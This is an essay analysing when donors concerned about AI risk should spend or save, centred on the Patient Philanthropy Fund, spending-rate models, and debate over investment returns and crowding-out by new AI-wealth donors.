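Cook and Corlouer modelled the trade-off between early and late spending for a single funder controlling all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder can save money or spend it on safety research and on influence over the companies that build AI. Both have diminishing returns and lose value over time, and influence fades fast, with a half-life of under three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again.

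The best average spending rates for the rest of that decade, as a share of the funder's money each year, were roughly these:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In 2022 the first column meant a wait of eight years for AGI, which is close to what Dickens and Alexander expect now. Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were then spending at most 3% a year. When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, a funder does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

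The details are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32bn of wealth in the effective altruism movement, more than half of it Sam Bankman-Fried's, and his company FTX collapsed weeks after they published. They also assumed that the money would initially grow by 20% a year, and found that slower growth lowered the best spending rate. In November 2022 Cook ran the model again with uncertainty about almost every input. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still several times what the patient fund pays out, but far below 35%.

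A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), found that a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and then switched to short ones gained 40% by changing its plans, while a funder who switched the other way gained 20%. By this estimate, a funder loses more by waiting too long than by spending too soon.

Cook has also asked when a patient funder changes what gets funded. A patient funder pays only for exceptional opportunities, and a large ordinary funder will pay for those as well as many lesser ones. While the large funder still has money, the patient funder only replaces some of its spending. The patient funder's savings make a difference only after the large funder runs out, or if the two disagree about what is worth funding. Short timelines make it less likely that the large funder will run out first, since the big donors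 may still be rich when AGI arrives. If Cook thought AGI was less likely than not this century, though, he would almost certainly want the effective giving community to spend less now.

### Waiting for a good opportunity before a deadline

All these models treat spending as a steady flow, but the Patient Philanthropy Fund plans to wait for good opportunities and then spend quickly. *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination* (Kosowsky 2024) studies a more similar problem, in which a funding agency has a budget that expires on a known date. Proposals arrive at random, and the agency learns how good each one is only when it arrives. It should fund a proposal if that does more good than keeping the money for proposals that might come later.

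For a single grant that the agency can't divide, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kosowsky's equation has a simple solution:

lowest quality worth accepting = n/(n + 2)

where n is the number of proposals the agency can still expect before the deadline. If one arrives each year on average, the agency should insist on a quality of 0.83 with ten years left, 0.5 with two years left and 0.33 with one. At the deadline it should accept anything. Its standards fall because each proposal is more likely than the last to be the final one, and unspent money is worth nothing.

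Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a real funder faces something closer to a constant yearly risk. The same reasoning then gives a fixed standard of about 0.64 if that risk is 10% and 0.78 if it is 3%. The funder would wait about three years on average in the first case and nearly five in the second. Both waits are far shorter than the decades for which the fund was designed, although this calculation leaves out investment returns.

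Rare, outstanding opportunities can still justify a long wait. In the earlier "watch then pounce" example, if AI raises the yearly risk of loss from 1% to 10%, waiting does about 3.1 times as much good as giving at once, down from 8.3. At that higher risk, giving at once becomes better only if the yearly chance of finding the outstanding grant falls from 5% to below about 1.2%. The case for this strategy therefore depends as much on the managers' ability to find such a grant as on when AGI arrives.

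### Late risks and split gifts

Cotton-Barratt (2020) argued in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now* that when donors expect the main dangers does not by itself determine whether they should spend or save, though people sometimes assume that expecting them soon favours spending and expecting them later favours saving. A donor who expects the worst dangers in later centuries might still do most good by spending today on people and institutions that will last, while one who expects a crisis in thirty years might invest until it is close. He was slightly more in favour of saving for donors who expect critical events soon, though he leaned towards spending overall.

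His point also applies to AI. With a median AGI forecast 24 years away, a donor could be very worried about AGI and still invest for a decade before giving. A median of seven years leaves much less time to invest first.

Founders Pledge recommends dividing gifts between the patient fund and its sister, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, and gives the example of two imaginary startup founders. Alex thinks transformative AI may come soon, is optimistic about current safety research, and expects work on today's military AI to help with later systems, so Alex gives 80% to the sister fund and 20% to the patient one. Bo expects powerful AI to differ so much from current machine learning that present safety work may be of little value. Bo also thinks it could arrive by surprise and suddenly require enormous resources, so Bo gives 80% to the patient fund. The other 20% goes to the sister fund because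 avoiding a war between the United States and China matters now.

Bo's reasoning now looks weaker because the systems that worry people grew out of the machine learning that Bo expected to be superseded. A surprise would also leave the committee little time to choose grants, and $3.2m is not an enormous sum. Founders Pledge concedes that splitting donations loses some expected value. In theory, a donor who thinks one fund does even 2% more good than another should give it everything, but Founders Pledge doubts that anyone can know this reliably enough to act on it.

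By 2024 experts were predicting that advanced AI would arrive sooner, and some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy. Founders Pledge acknowledged this but still advised people who saw AI as the more urgent need to "hedge your bets". That advice is sensible for someone who can't choose between the forecasts. But a small donor's hedge barely changes the overall mix of spending and saving, and anyone whose median forecast puts advanced AI seven years away has little reason to save much for later giving.

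### Whether short timelines should trigger the fund

The fund's rule for large grants covers an extraordinary "time" as well as an extraordinary need or opportunity. A decade in which AI may transform the world seems to qualify. But in its 2024 review, Founders Pledge wrote that "no outsized need or opportunity has demanded a large grant" since the fund began. In the same review, it cited the new AI forecasts as a reason for donors to diversify, but not as a reason for the fund to spend.

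In November 2026, the fund's page showed no sign of a change. Founders Pledge says there that the right moment may be "years, decades, or even centuries ahead", and names no forecast or event in AI that would lead the committee to act. The small grant to METR addresses the question indirectly, since its stated purpose includes informing decisions about AI safety timing and preparedness. Meanwhile, the sister fund gave over $1m in six months to projects on the risks of frontier AI because "those risks are no longer hypothetical", according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

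Five years without a large grant is weak evidence that the committee is too cautious. If an outstanding opportunity has a 5% chance of appearing each year, there is a 77% chance of seeing none in five years. But the January 2020 post that first proposed the fund included a second trigger for spending, a sharp rise in the risk of losing the money. Short timelines fit this trigger better, and it doesn't require a single outstanding opportunity. Meeting it would be a reason to raise the yearly payments.

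Under the lone funder's rule with η = 1, the fund would pay out about $95,000 a year using the experts' median date for transformative AI, and about $320,000 using Dickens's. In 2025 it paid out $5,393. Even paying out its maximum of 1% a year would fit that rule only if the median date were about 2095 and the money faced no other risks. Besides the reasons given earlier for paying out so little, the committee could argue that it is saving the money until there is a fire alarm, but it would need to decide in advance what would count as one.

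## Whether high returns on AI investments favour waiting

Seven years of ordinary returns can't make up for a 50% chance that AI makes the money useless, but a tenfold return would, because each dollar saved would then be worth an expected $5. In July 2026 William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, argued that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect at least a tenfold return. MacAskill co-wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Davidson has written reports on AI timelines and on how AI could help people stage coups.

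### The case for spending during the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Davidson made their case in a podcast dated 30 July 2026 on Forethought's *Follow our research*. It was an informal conversation about early-stage research. Forethought had also shown a draft by MacAskill to a few outsiders, but does not appear to have published it.

Some proponents of giving later think investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original amount, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in AI's future impact. They also reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for giving. They think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when it will buy things that nobody can buy now.

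The main limit on spending a large sum quickly is labour. A charity that suddenly receives $1bn can't hire thousands of capable people in a year, and those it does hire need managers. AI that could replace human workers would remove this limit. A donor could set AI researchers to work on defences against biological attack, on information security, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. MacAskill and Davidson would also use them on neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. They expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do.

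They also had doubts about waiting. New donors might crowd out the old ones, a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and lavish spending might attract grifters. A donor's values could also drift while saving for a long time, so they discussed handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill worried most that good philanthropy may depend on learning from successive real-world attempts. If a grant takes a year to show results, even a thousand AI grantmakers would have to wait that year, so donors would need to start practising now.

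Both thought the case was much weaker for small donors. That makes sense, because hiring limits matter most to someone with billions to spend. A person with $10,000 can usually find an organisation that can use it this year.

### Whether AI investments can return that much

Two months earlier, Dickens had argued about investment returns with a forum user called OscarD, who thought Dickens's donation model should include them. OscarD suggested expecting returns of 50% to 100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. Over the seven years of Dickens's median timeline, those rates would multiply the money by 17 and 128, close to MacAskill and Davidson's range.

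OscarD also gave an argument that doesn't rely on past performance. If AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital today and will make up nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, a stake in those industries would grow about thirtyfold. Over a decade, that is a return of roughly 40% a year.

Dickens told OscarD that an investor should either extrapolate from history, using the whole market's long-run return of about 5%, or have a reason to expect AI to beat the market that other investors have overlooked. Everyone can see how well AI funds have done, so by default the gains are already priced in. Dickens cited 1988 research, which found that shares tend to lag after doing very well for three to five years. He accepted that AI shares might still be a good investment, but thought most arguments for them were poor.

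Dickens is right that a fund's recent returns are weak evidence of its future returns. His objection doesn't defeat the argument from AI's share of capital, though, because that argument depends on a forecast that most investors may not believe. A donor who bets on that forecast has to be right about how fast AI will advance and which companies will keep the profits. The companies' size also makes very high returns harder to achieve. If Anthropic is worth $900bn, a tenfold rise would make it worth $9tn, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth $90tn, nearly three times what the United States produces in a year. Even a tenfold rise between August 2026 and the end of 2029 would require growth of about 97% a year.

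A commenter on Manifund's reply to MacAskill similarly objected to treating the returns on AI investments as known in advance, though he owned as many of these investments as he could get. If high returns were that easy, he wrote, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street instead.

### What a 50% return would do to the spending rule

Suppose OscarD is right and the money earns 50% a year, with a 10% yearly discount rate because of AI. The lone funder's rule then gives these shares to spend each year, next to the shares for an ordinary return:

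| η (how fast returns to spending diminish) | Return of 5% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 23% |

High returns favour waiting only in the top row of the table. They make no difference when η is 1, and when η is 1.5 they favour spending more than twice as fast, because a donor who will soon be far richer gains little from saving an extra dollar.

The 50% annual return is only an illustration, because such returns cannot last. At that rate, $1bn would become $3.3tn in twenty years and $192tn in thirty. If the boom lasted a few years and ordinary returns followed, the right share would lie somewhere between the two columns. Even a donor who is optimistic about AI stocks therefore needs to know how quickly good giving opportunities run out before deciding whether to wait.

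### The other donors are getting richer too

The rule also assumes that nobody else is paying for the same work. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, made this its main objection in August 2026. According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure is 30% to 50%. For a donor with $10bn, the draft's estimate comes to $500m and Manifund's to between $3bn and $5bn.

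Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1bn this year and supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, they will have $10bn. But people whose wealth is tied up in AI companies are waiting to give $100bn a year, and their stock will have grown tenfold too. They will then be giving about $1tn a year, so despite the high return, the donor's share of the funding will have fallen from 50% to about 1%.

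Manifund treats a donor's impact as proportional to their share of the funding. On that assumption, waiting is better only if philanthropy as a whole can achieve fifty times as much in that later year. Someone who thinks the intelligence explosion will settle the entire future could believe this, but it is a lot to assume. Waiting could also be better if returns diminish very slowly. In this example, η would have to be below about 0.35, so that doubling a year's spending makes an extra dollar at most about a fifth less useful.

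The $100bn matches the top of the range that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counted three sources of money:

| Source | Basis | Assets for giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850bn | $220bn |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a combined stake of about 13% in a company worth $900bn | $90bn |
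| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of their charitable accounts, raised for the higher share price | $60bn |

The total is about $370bn, so spending 10% a year would come to $37bn. Ransohoff reached roughly $100bn by assuming that both companies double in value and that worried donors spend 15%. So if Manifund took its figure from her, its $1tn counts some of the growth twice. That $1tn would also exceed all charitable giving in the United States, about $600bn a year.

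Valuations have changed since, but not enough to matter here. *Most donors get risk wrong* values Anthropic at $965bn, which would make the founders' pledges worth about $100bn. The new donors' pace of giving is much less certain. Ransohoff called her sums "napkin math" and warned that the companies could stumble, as FTX did, or that donors might spend more cautiously. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. That rate may be a better estimate for Anthropic's founders and staff than for the OpenAI Foundation, since foundations pay out 5% to 9% on average.

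Manifund's example can be run again with slower giving:

| New donors' yearly giving today | After tenfold growth | Share of a donor who waited and gives $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $1tn | 1% |
| $37bn | $370bn | 3% |
| $3.7bn (1% of assets) | $37bn | 21% |

Even in the bottom row, waiting cuts the donor's share by more than half. But in that case philanthropy would need to matter only about two and a half times as much during the intelligence explosion as it does now for waiting to be better, and that is much easier to believe than fifty times.

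Crowding also depends on what the new donors want to fund. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a collection of posts from the Center for Global Development, a think tank on global poverty, includes one arguing that donors could spend $50bn a year effectively. It also proposes developing and distributing new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people. Fields like that can absorb a lot of money before extra dollars become much less useful. Research on AI risk is a far smaller field, so a few new billionaires could quickly fill its funding gap.

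This reverses Trammell's argument, in which impatient funders spend early and leave later years short, because many of the new AI donors can't easily spend yet. According to Semafor's September article *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, most of the money was expected to come from stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI planned for later in the year. Other donors prefer to keep their shares. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that when Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April, so few did that buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted.

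Money is therefore scarce now and may be plentiful in a few years. A patient donor does the most good by giving in the years that others neglect, which here are the next few. Trammell's usual advice to give later would be right again if the new donors spent their fortunes quickly and then stopped giving, provided that money still mattered by then.

### Building organisations while people are in charge

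Manifund also thinks early grants create later opportunities. New organisations have to work out what to do, earn outsiders' trust and learn to work together, and donors need practice at telling good grants from bad. All of this takes time, and MacAskill has the same worry about learning. In the podcast he said that the best use of money now will often be whatever lets a donor give more, and give it well, at the crucial moment. Manifund agrees, but thinks ordinary grants already do much of this. They disagree more about how many early grants are worth making than about what those grants are for.

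MacAskill estimated that present opportunities could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks they could absorb far more, and points to the $20bn it expects people to spend on the 2026 American elections. It argues that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. But charities can't pay for election campaigns, so only people who haven't yet put their money in a foundation or a donor-advised fund can use it this way. Manifund's other suggestions include giving $100m to its own grant programme, in which it has an interest.

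Its remaining objection is about control. MacAskill suggested that a donor might one day let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund replied that giving such a system hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and that donors should spend while people still have some power. This seems right for alignment research, because a donor who waits for trustworthy AI will be too late to fund the work needed to make it trustworthy. The objection is weaker for vaccines or information security, where people could check much of what the AI produced.

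### Survival or a better future

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *AI #181* (2026), where he called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and said that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. He argued that by the time the investments pay off, either everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost control, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He also objected that investing in AI may speed up the danger. He did not object to hedging against different futures or to people saving for themselves.

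Mowshowitz leaves out the period that MacAskill and Davidson care about most, when AI is already doing much of the work but people can still affect the outcome. A donor could do a lot in that period if it lasts two years, but Mowshowitz is close to right if it lasts only two weeks. His point about speeding up AI applies mainly to people who put new money into AI companies, since buying existing shares from another investor doesn't directly fund the company.

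Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a more sympathetic explanation of the dispute. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that an average surviving future is only 10% as good as the best one. The expected value is 8% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase it to 9%, while raising the average quality to 20% instead would increase it to 16%.

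Carol N thought that a donor with this view might see more clearly how to improve the future once the intelligence explosion had begun. That gives MacAskill, but not Mowshowitz, a reason to save. The reason is incomplete, because the quality of the future may depend on who holds power when the explosion starts, and people are deciding that now. Manifund's example of elections fits MacAskill's priorities at least as well as Manifund's.

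### A small fund that owns the whole market

The argument for saving applies only weakly to the Patient Philanthropy Fund. With $3.2m, the fund is much smaller than the donors MacAskill and Davidson had in mind, and it owns a global index instead of a portfolio of AI companies. If AI made up 3% of its holdings and rose thirtyfold while the rest stayed flat, the fund would grow to about $6m. A stock index probably contains more AI than that, and if the share were a fifth, the fund would grow to about $22m. But a donor who owned only AI shares would have thirty times as much as before, so the better AI investments did, the further the fund would fall behind new donors with AI wealth.

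Switching to AI funds would be hard. OscarD noted that the ones he had in mind are difficult to get into without being very wealthy, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund plans to wait until it holds $10m before investing more widely. Switching also wouldn't solve the problem of crowding. If new donors really gave $37bn a year, they would give an amount equal to the fund's entire balance every 46 minutes.

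The index makes more sense as protection against a collapse of the AI boom. The new donors own shares in the same few companies, so a collapse would make them all poorer, and the organisations they support would lose their funders at once. A fund invested across the whole market would lose less, and each dollar it had left would do more good. The fund could also pay for work that people with fortunes in AI may prefer to avoid, such as campaigns to slow AI down. That work is short of donors today, so the fund has no reason to wait for a crash before supporting it.
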